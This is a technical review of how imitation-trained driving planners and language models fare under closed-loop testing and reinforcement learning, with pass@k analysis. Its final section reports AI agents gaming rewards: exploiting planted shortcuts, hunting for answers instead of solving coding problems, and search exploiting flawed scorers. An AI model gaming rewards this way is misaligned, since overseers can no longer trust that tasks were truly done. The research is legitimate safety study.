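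Cheng and colleagues also report that PlanTF generalises better than PDM-Closed to difficult scenarios. However, they chose these scenarios because PDM-Closed did worst on them, which favours any other planner. PlanTF scored 73 to PDM-Closed's 65 when traffic replayed its recorded movements, but 62 to PDM-Closed's 75 when traffic reacted to the planner's car.

### When open-loop results predict driving

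Within one family of models, better imitation can go with better driving. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models of up to 118 million parameters at the driverless-car company Waymo, using 447,000 hours of human driving. They kept the design the same and varied the model size and the amount of training. As the training compute $C$ grew, imitation loss fell along a power law, and so did the number of failures $\eta$ in 30-second closed-loop simulations:

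$$\eta(C) = aC^{b} + K$$

Here $b$ is negative and $K$ is the number of failures that would remain no matter how much compute went into training. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a behaviour-cloned driver. Its imitation losses and its closed-loop goal and collision rates all followed power laws in the number of training scenes.

The Waymo result partly reflects how Baniodeh and colleagues defined failure. They counted a scenario as a failure if the car collided, made much more progress than the human driver, or made much less. Two of these three criteria measure imitation, so some agreement with imitation loss is unsurprising.

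They suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives. PlanTF's results fit this explanation, since adding past motion to the input improved one score and worsened the other. Imitation loss is a reasonable way to decide whether a larger version of the same model is worth training, but a poor way to choose between designs.

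Open-loop tests can also measure something closer to driving quality. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, takes a single 4-second plan and simulates it while the other traffic replays its recorded movements. Its main score is

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

The first two terms penalise at-fault collisions and leaving the drivable area, and either can reduce the score to zero. The others measure time to collision, comfort and progress. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% of full progress scores 0.92. The formula has no term for distance from the human path, which is what displacement error measures.

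*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) compares planners' published open-loop results with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the planners in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

| Open-loop measure | Planners compared | Rank correlation with driving score |
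|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| NAVSIM progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM collision avoidance | 8 | 0.45 |

Lower displacement error should go with better driving, so if it were a reliable measure, its correlation with driving performance would be near −1. The published rankings give about −0.14, not the −0.36 that Wang and colleagues report, but with seven planners neither value is distinguishable from zero. The NAVSIM score was a far better predictor. Collision avoidance alone predicted little, probably because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

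The planner SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues say it dropped because excessive caution led to penalties for slow driving. The data give this explanation little support, because SafeDrive also ranked third for progress, ahead of two planners that beat it on Bench2Drive, and the scoring rules for this comparison report slow driving separately.

The correlation of 0.90 is less certain than it looks because it comes from only eight planners, which differ in their cameras, networks and training data. Repeated runs of one model can also differ by about 5 points on Bench2Drive.

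### Why models fail simple turns

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) found that good NAVSIM results are misleading for turns. It tested leading models on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators built from real recordings. On NAVSIM, the plans of four of these models succeeded on 86–95% of turns. When the same models drove the car, they passed 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the closed-loop rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

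NAVSIM starts every plan at or near a position that the human driver reached, so a model never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that, inside junctions, one model's plan strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's positions, and in 12% when it started from positions the model had reached by itself.

They then tested which errors caused the failures. For each of three models, they chose turns that the model normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entrance. When they rotated it in the direction each model was sensitive to, the models failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

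In the reverse experiment, Gao and colleagues took 71 failed turns and rotated each new plan to cancel the car's heading error. The car completed 36 of them without incident. When they rotated the plans by the same angles in random directions, it completed only 3. In these cases the models planned nearly the right turn but didn't correct small heading errors before they grew.

### Scoring several candidates

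PDM-Closed's method of scoring proposals also works with learned models, but the proposals may be too similar for scoring to help much. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from the Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a driving model trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. After imitation alone, the model scored 88.2 on NAVSIM. Choosing the best of six sampled plans in each scene, using the benchmark's own score, raised the score only to 89.3.

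Another test shows that the gain was so small because the model's six plans varied little. On a separate set of scenes, the six plans had an average displacement error of 0.42 metres over 3 seconds, and the closest of them had an error of 0.39 metres. The figures for another model, Alpamayo 1.5, were 0.36 and 0.17, so its plans were much more varied.

One way to get more variety is to imitate only part of the plan. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to imitate the driver's path but not the speed. The road largely determines the path, while many speeds can be acceptable. The researchers compared two expert driving programs and found that they braked at clearly different points in the same scenario.

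Their model scores a fixed set of speeds for the risk of collision and for the ability to stop at red lights and stop signs. For lights and signs, the training labels depend on the deceleration needed to stop within a distance $d$:

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

A car 25 metres from the line needs to brake at 2 m/s² if it is travelling at 10 m/s, and at 4.5 m/s² if it is travelling at 15 m/s. The label falls smoothly from 1 at comfortable braking to 0 at the maximum allowed. The collision labels use the recorded movements of other road users, so training needs no simulator.

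On Bench2Drive, this method raised the driving scores of two older models, UniAD and VAD, by 28.5 and 32.7 points. It slightly lowered the score of a stronger recent model, TFv6, but made the car much better at following a speed requested by the user.

### Training on the model's own driving

A model can also learn to recover from its own mistakes. Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, lets a partly trained model drive, labels the situations it reaches with the better actions to take there, and adds these examples to the training data. The model still learns by imitation, but its examples include situations that the human drivers never reached.

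Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, applied this to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane but cannot turn at junctions. They kept its vision network fixed and trained about 5% of the parameters. The method has four steps:

1. Train the model on human recordings, with a new input for the route.
2. Let it drive in AlpaSim, one of the photorealistic simulators used in *LaWanle*, and keep the situations it reaches before its first serious error.
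3. Use a program with access to the map to calculate a path back to the correct position in the lane, usually within 2 to 3 seconds.
4. Train the model on the human recordings and all the corrections collected so far, then repeat from step 2.

In their test, a scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from its route. Otherwise the score depends on progress, with full marks for covering 80% of the distance the human drove.

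| Model | Average score | Scenes that scored zero, of 433 |
|---|---|---|
| Original openpilot | 0.377 | 247 |
| After training on human recordings | 0.766 | 91 |
| After training on its own driving | 0.907 | 35 |

Leaving the path corrections out of the final training lowered the score by 0.117, which removed most of the gain from the second stage. Gao and colleagues developed the method on these same 433 scenes, so the final score may be somewhat too high. But the model came third in a competition with private test scenes, and post-training raised its scores on two other closed-loop benchmarks.

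*LaWanle* reports the effect of the same two-stage approach on turns. In AlpaSim, the share of turns passed rose from 19% to 51% after training on recordings, then to 76% after closed-loop training. In the two simulators where the model had not trained, the share rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47% over both stages.

Training on artificial mistakes was less useful at this point. Gao and colleagues pushed the trained car off its line at turns, labelled the way back and trained the model further on this data. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained for equally long without the new data. Yet it passed no more turns than that model when driving by itself.

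In *Lao Siji*, the corrections taught steering but not braking. The car caused about 15 front collisions per test both before and after closed-loop training. Without a separate rule for following the vehicle ahead, front collisions rose to 76.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Reinforcement learning can reward a good plan that differs from the recorded one. In its second training phase, Qwen-Drive-1.0 generates eight plans for each scene, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward includes the NAVSIM score for NAVSIM scenes and, for every source of data, a term for staying close to the recorded path.

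This raised the model's NAVSIM score from 88.2 to 90.7. Improving the proposals therefore helped more than selecting perfectly from six imitated plans, which scored 89.3. The closed-loop results, from 916 AlpaSim scenarios, are a better check because the reward did not include the AlpaSim score.

| Measure in AlpaSim | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 24% | 12% |
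| At-fault close encounters | 12% | 11% |
| All close encounters | 38% | 41% |
| Progress | 54% | 48% |
| At-fault score | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Score counting all events | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The model left the road half as often, but it travelled less far and had slightly more close encounters overall. The at-fault score is the distance travelled divided by the number of events the car caused, so it rose. A score that also counts other vehicles' mistakes did not change. The model stayed on the road more reliably even though it imitated slightly less accurately, with displacement error on the separate set of scenes rising by 3 to 5 centimetres.

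### Optimising a simulator's score

A planner can exploit gaps in any scoring formula. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* gives the example of DriveWAM, which had an at-fault score of 0.53, compared with Qwen-Drive's 0.37. DriveWAM often stood still or moved only briefly, so it caused few accidents, but other traffic kept having incidents around it. Its progress was 35%, and its score for all events was 0.10.

Training on human judgements carries a similar risk. On scenes whose human ratings were used as the reward, Qwen-Drive's average rating rose from 7.95 to 8.45, above the human driver's 8.13. On new scenes, it rose only from 7.78 to 7.91.

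PDM-Closed had an advantage of this kind on nuPlan, because its scorer closely resembled the benchmark's formula. With reacting traffic, it scored 92, while a replay of the human's path scored 80. The higher score doesn't mean PDM-Closed drives better than the human, because the replay's controller sometimes drifted from the recorded path, and a replay can't respond when the simulated traffic behaves differently from the recorded traffic.

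A model can also learn bad habits from simulated traffic. Replayed vehicles don't react to the car under test, so one may hit it from behind if it starts late after a correct stop. The AlpaSim test used in *Lao Siji* ignores traffic lights and penalises slow driving, and the training targets never called for the model to slow down. In 31 of the 35 front collisions where the human driver's timing was known, the model was ahead of the human, typically by 2 seconds. Gao and colleagues think the training targets and a minimum-speed rule may have contributed, but did not test this.

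### What human recordings still provide

Most of the improvement in *Lao Siji* came from human recordings, which raised the score by 0.389. Closed-loop training added another 0.141. Part of the 0.389 gain came from giving the model a route to follow, which the original openpilot lacked.

Later in training, copying more of the human's behaviour could do harm. When the model learned directly from the human recordings of the simulated scenes, its score fell by 0.071. If the car reaches a place where the human never was, the recording describes a different position and moment in the traffic. Gao and colleagues therefore used only the human's position within the lane from these recordings. Longer training on recordings gave the lowest displacement error among the versions they compared, but also the largest increase in scenes with an at-fault collision or a departure from the road.

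Choosing plans by safety criteria does not always give better plans than choosing them by imitation. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe the evidence from closed-loop tests with reacting traffic as mixed. Adding safety criteria to the Hydra-NeXt planner brought only marginal gains over imitation. SparseDriveV2 performed best when it scored candidates only on their similarity to human driving, and it had the highest driving score of the eight planners in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

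Recordings also contain manoeuvres that a designer may leave out. All 15 of PDM-Closed's proposals follow the same lane, so the planner cannot change lanes, even with a better scorer.

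## Language-model reasoning: imitated solutions and what further training can reach

A program can check the answer to a maths problem far faster than a simulator can run a drive, so researchers can sample hundreds of attempts at each problem from a language model and count the problems it solves at least once. This count measures coverage almost directly.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Developers often start teaching it to reason by supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on written solutions. The state is the problem plus the solution so far, and the action is the next token. Training weights every token equally, whether it is part of the key idea or a routine phrase. Reward comes only at the end of a solution, when a checker compares the final answer with the known one or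 runs the model's program. The fine-tuned model can answer on its own or serve as a proposal model, generating many solutions for the checker to test.

### Accuracy and coverage

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For one problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For larger $k$, pass@k is the success rate of a planner that draws $k$ candidates and chooses among them with a perfect scorer. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

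Anything that raises pass@1 on a single problem also raises pass@k, but the two can move in opposite directions across several problems. For example, a broad model might solve each problem with probability 0.1, while a narrow model solves half of them with probability 0.6 and never solves the rest.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10% | 52% | 99.5% |
| Narrow | 30% | 50% | 50% |

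Training that turned the broad model into the narrow one would triple its accuracy but halve the number of problems a long search could solve. A user who has no checker and must accept the first answer would still benefit. The broad model is better for a user with a checker and at least seven attempts. Similarly, AlphaGo's search worked better with the weaker but more varied of its two policy networks.

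### Longer imitation can reduce coverage

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found this trade-off in a real model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. The model answered directly, without written reasoning.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
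|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 epochs | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 epochs | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 epochs | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

They attribute the fall to overconfidence. Longer training put more probability on the model's most likely answer to each problem, but only a small share of the high-confidence answers were correct, so further samples tended to repeat the same mistakes. Easy training problems contributed most to this. Late in the first epoch, further training on the easiest problems already made the model worse at finding correct answers within 256 attempts.

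Some of the coverage at large $k$ probably comes from guessing, since a model that writes only a short answer can be right by chance. The effect was also much weaker when the model learned to write out its reasoning. In that case, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five, a drop close to the margin of error.

### What reinforcement learning needs from its starting model

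Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), so the problem has no effect on training, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces such a group in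 92% of cases. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty, because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play.

Accuracy after fine-tuning can be a poor guide to accuracy after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and averaged their results over seven maths benchmarks. In one set of runs with a Llama model, accuracy after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy. Training a Mistral model on the same examples for eight epochs instead of two improved its results before reinforcement learning but worsened them after it. Fine-tuning on only the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly at first but led to a lower final score.

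Across four comparisons, pass@64 had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.98 with final accuracy, against 0.69 to 0.78 for pass@1. It predicted the exact final score less reliably, explaining only 57% of the variation in one comparison. Kang and colleagues did not test either predictor on their Qwen3 models, whose final scores were nearly the same whatever fine-tuning came first.

### Sharpening or extending the base model

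Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only sharpens it, raising the probability of solutions that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) could already produce.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems once both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the AIME 2024 contest, a base model could also solve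 nearly all the problems its trained version solved.

Because a model given hundreds of attempts could guess the right answer, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the base model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in a school-maths benchmark and for 5 of 6 in AIME, leaving out one ambiguous case. Programming tasks, where guessing is nearly impossible, showed the same crossover. Their evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is weaker. The base model gave the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability, but they checked this on only two problems.

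A second objection is that the total number of solvable problems can fall even when training makes some new ones solvable. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under the usual reinforcement learning procedure, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the model was trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the gains outweighed the losses, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level.

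Yue and colleagues might also have stopped training too early. *ProRL* (Liu and others, 2025) argues that long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) tested the models released from that work on problems their base model had failed in all 1,024 attempts. The table shows how many of these problems the trained models solved with the same number of attempts.

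| Model | Training | Problems the base failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, version 2 | longer reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| Skywork-OR1 | reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation from a teacher | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation from a teacher | 116 | 66.4% |

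Longer training added only two solved problems between ProRL's versions. Skywork-OR1 did better, perhaps because its training encouraged more exploration. But failing 1,024 times doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach. A base model with a 1-in-2,000 chance per attempt has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024, and a 40% chance of solving the problem in a fresh set of 1,024 without further training. Some of the apparent extension of what models can solve may therefore be luck. The distilled models had different base models and training, so their much higher rates don't measure the advantage of distillation exactly.

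Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, raises a different problem, which is that a model may fail only because it runs out of tokens. Yang compared 20 released models with their bases on physics and maths, and divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

- finishing, or reaching an answer within the token limit
- reliability, or being right more often once finished
- reach, or solving problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

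At the response-length limit used in its training, ProRL's second version improved on physics only because it finished more of its answers. Reliability rose in all 16 models whose base models usually finished within the limit, but reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After more sampling or a reading of the solutions, only five still counted as solved by the trained model alone.

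This strict definition of reach excludes problems where the base model was never right but sometimes ran out of tokens. With those problems included, the figure for ProRL's second version would be 6.7 points. Physics was also mostly outside these models' training. Even so, the evidence suggests that in open models of up to 32 billion parameters, standard reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and adds a few new solutions.

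### Whole solutions and component skills

In *Primitives and Paths* (November 2026), Qu argued that the dispute has no single answer because the result depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them correctly, the problem is composition. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first.

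An experiment by Yuan and others, which Qu describes, falls into the middle case. The model had learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, but had never seen them combined as $f(g(x))$, and reinforcement learning taught it the combination. In Qu's own tests on three small models, however, a model that could perform every component reliably still failed to improve if no complete solution turned up during training. A modest number of worked combinations produced occasional successes, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

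In other controlled experiments, training on both the component skills and the combined tasks also mattered. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that first learned component skills and then had reinforcement learning on combinations scored 36.9% on a zero-shot test, compared with 10.5% from imitating solutions to combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on separate skills produced little or no gain on chains of different skills, while training on the chains themselves produced a clear gain.

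Sharpening and extending are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that success falls exponentially with the length of a solution. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 165 attempts. If practice on easier problems raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it would succeed 35% of the time. The model would have learned no new kind of step, but it would regularly solve a problem that had seemed out of reach in a short test.

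The order of training also matters, because fine-tuning on solutions to a set of questions can leave less coverage for reinforcement learning to add. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after such fine-tuning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, whereas reinforcement learning from an earlier checkpoint, not trained on the solutions, raised both. The controlled study *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains in pass@128 only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but within reach.

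### Models that use tools

Maths and programming may favour base models, because the text they were trained on contains so many solutions in those subjects. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested tasks in which a model has to call tools and respond to the results over several turns. It compared 14 recent open models, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, before and after their developers' full post-training, the training that follows pre-training on general text. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, each version of the largest Gemma 4 model made 128 attempts per task.

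| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model far more dependable on a quarter of the tasks, but its coverage fell from 87.6% to 56.0%, the same trade-off as in the toy example but in a full-scale model. The base model overtook the post-trained one after about three attempts, whereas the smallest Gemma base model had still not overtaken its post-trained version after 128. By Oh and colleagues' measure, post-training reduced the benefit of extra attempts in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

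These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning and other methods. In the main comparison, Oh and colleagues switched off the post-trained models' extended reasoning. They gave only the base models a special prompt and a more forgiving way to call tools, because these additions made the post-trained models worse. The results provide little evidence about the same post-trained models with extended reasoning switched on, or about much larger models.

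### Training for several attempts

If a checker will test $N$ attempts, training can aim for at least one success instead of accuracy on a single try. Chen, Raventós and colleagues replace the usual loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded answer, with

$$-\log\left(1 - (1-p)^N\right)$$

The new loss multiplies the ordinary training signal for each example by

$$F = \frac{N p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

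For $N = 256$, this factor is 0.88 when the answer has a probability of 0.1%, 0.21 at 1% and almost zero at 10%. Once 256 attempts are almost certain to include the answer, training shifts to other problems. With written reasoning and $N = 64$, five epochs of the new loss gave a higher pass@64 than ordinary cloning (64.3% against 60.9%) but a lower pass@1 (7.8% against 9.9%). The best setting therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make.

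They also applied the idea to individual steps of formal proofs, each checked by the proof assistant Lean. A setting $M$ keeps the model's confidence in any one step near $1/M$, so the model considers about $M$ options at each step. A proof of $k$ steps then has a probability of about $M^{-k}$. A six-step proof turns up about once in 4,096 attempts with $M = 4$, and about once in 262,144 with $M = 8$. Small values of $M$ therefore suit long proofs, while large values suit short proofs that need an unusual step.

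No single setting improved the success rate on theorems from Lean's mathematics library by more than 0.9 percentage points. Five models with different settings together solved 62.2% of the theorems, while the ordinary model solved 57.0% with the same total number of attempts. Most of the gain came from variety among the candidates, as it did with PDM-Closed's driving proposals.

### Preserving rare solutions

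Reinforcement learning can also focus on problems where coverage is still low. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. At $k = 256$, this multiplier is 256 for a problem the model never solves, about 20 at a success probability of 1%, and almost zero at 10%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues weight each problem by its results in eight attempts, using a version of this formula that allows for uncertainty about $p$. In their main experiments, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6, a problem with one success gets 2.1, and problems with four or more successes drop out of training.

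Their method gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of comparing it with the group's average. Even when all eight answers in a group are wrong, training therefore lowers their probability and leaves more for other answers. On OlympiadBench, a harder maths benchmark, the method raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while a simple policy-gradient method lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, although this is only three more problems out of 30. GRPO was slightly better at pass@1 on both MATH and AIME.

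Stopping training earlier is a simpler option. With another training method, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%. A method by Oh and colleagues instead varies the randomness of sampling during training, raising it on difficult tasks and lowering it on easy ones. In two tool-using environments, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage.

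Adding randomness only after training is less effective, because randomly varying the wording doesn't bring back a method that the model has almost stopped using. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

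### Rewards for individual steps

All these methods preserve or redistribute solutions that the model can already reach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) lists other techniques for adding new solutions, including search, distillation and supervision of individual steps.

A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution. People can label the steps as right or wrong, or a program can estimate each step's value by having a language model complete the solution from that point many times. Suppose 20% of completions are correct after step 1, 50% after step 2 and 10% after step 3. The drop after step 2 suggests that step 3 is the likely mistake, whereas the final answer would show only that the solution failed. A search can then go back to step 2 and try a different step 3.

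Scores from completions are a value function for the model that wrote the completions. Like the clone's values in the quick/invest example, they are higher for a familiar method than for a better one that the model hasn't mastered. Human labels avoid this problem but can reward steps that are correct but useless. Lean checks steps exactly, but it too can accept a valid step that leads away from a proof.

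If training adds up the step scores, the model can raise its reward by padding its answers. Ten trivial steps that score 0.9 each earn 9, while a good five-step solution with the same score per step earns 4.5. Rewarding the change in score at each step removes this incentive, because the intermediate scores cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. But it doesn't correct wrong scores, and a search over thousands of steps will tend to find the ones that the reward model overrates.

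### Learning from successful searches

A model can also learn by imitating its own successes, as the Hex and Go programs did. The developer samples many solutions, keeps those that pass the check and fine-tunes the model on them. Sampling more solutions helps most when successes are rare. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts have about an 8% chance of including a success, but 1,000 attempts almost always include one.

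Imitating every success would favour easy problems. With 100 attempts each, a problem solved 90% of the time contributes about 90 solutions, and one solved 1% of the time contributes about one. Keeping the same number of solutions per problem avoids this imbalance, but the training data still can't include solutions that the model's own searches never find. Reinforcement learning that only reweights the model's samples has the same limit, as does the KL-penalised optimum for robot planners.

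Distillation from a stronger model can supply solutions that the base model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved far more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Distillation requires a suitable teacher and usually many of its solutions.

Cai and colleagues use much less teaching. In each of three rounds, the model attempts every training problem 256 times, and they pick 20 problems near the limit of what it can solve, half of them unsolved. The model imitates a teacher's solutions to these, and GRPO then trains it on a wider range of problems. Across five models and three maths benchmarks, average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Two of the benchmarks were AIME contests with 30 problems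 each, so solving one more AIME problem raises a model's three-benchmark average by 1.1 points.

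## Keeping a planner close to imitated behaviour for safety

In the earlier cases, staying close to imitated behaviour often kept planners from finding plans with a high return. This is a handicap only if the return measures what people want. If it doesn't, the highest-scoring plans may be harmful, and a planner that can't reach them does less damage. The chemical searches that found more "solved" routes but fewer known ones may be a mild case of this problem.

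Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. To prevent this, some researchers propose limiting how far a system can move from trusted behaviour, or how far into the future its training counts rewards. Such limits can exclude harmful long-term plans, but they also exclude useful ones.

### Reward gaming in recent models

Current AI agents often take a shortcut when a task offers one. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for seven agents, and 57.1% of judgements classed the agent's final solution as reward gaming. The rate ranged from 20.8% to 76.1% across agents. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. Because the shortcuts were planted, these figures don't show how often agents game rewards in ordinary work.

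Return optimisation probably contributes to models exploiting flaws. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model with more reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this result only suggestive because it covers one model family on one benchmark. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that did leak answers, but the attempts alone don't establish the cause.

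Long tasks give a model more time to look for flaws to exploit. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long programming tasks, some attempts to game the tasks took more than 30 steps. They used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. None of the attempts earned any reward.

Search can also exploit a flawed score without any training. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a robot policy that proposes several short action sequences. A simulator scores them for progress and safety, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. They added errors to the simulator and compared the results with those from accurate scoring on 60 tasks.

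| Selection | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate scores | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, flawed scores | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, a wide search with flawed scores was still slightly better than no search, but it lost most of the safety benefit. Results on some groups of tasks got worse as the search grew. In one group involving people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, while violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose this group because it showed the effect strongly.

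Filtering out candidates that the simulator predicts to be unsafe still lets some unsafe choices through. With noisy position estimates, the number of these rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more actions that the simulator wrongly rates as both safe and useful.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between copying people and maximising a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarises the idea. A quantilizer chooses an action as follows:

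1. Start from a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by their estimated utility.
3. Keep the best-ranked actions until their probabilities under $\gamma$ add up to a chosen fraction $q$.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under $\gamma$.

With $q = 1$ this is plain imitation, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches choosing the highest-ranked action.

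The kept actions had a total probability of $q$, so making their probabilities add up to 1 multiplies each of them by $1/q$. Every other action gets zero. The quantilizer's distribution $Q$ therefore satisfies $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every action. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ causes, which the designer need not know. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}{q}$$

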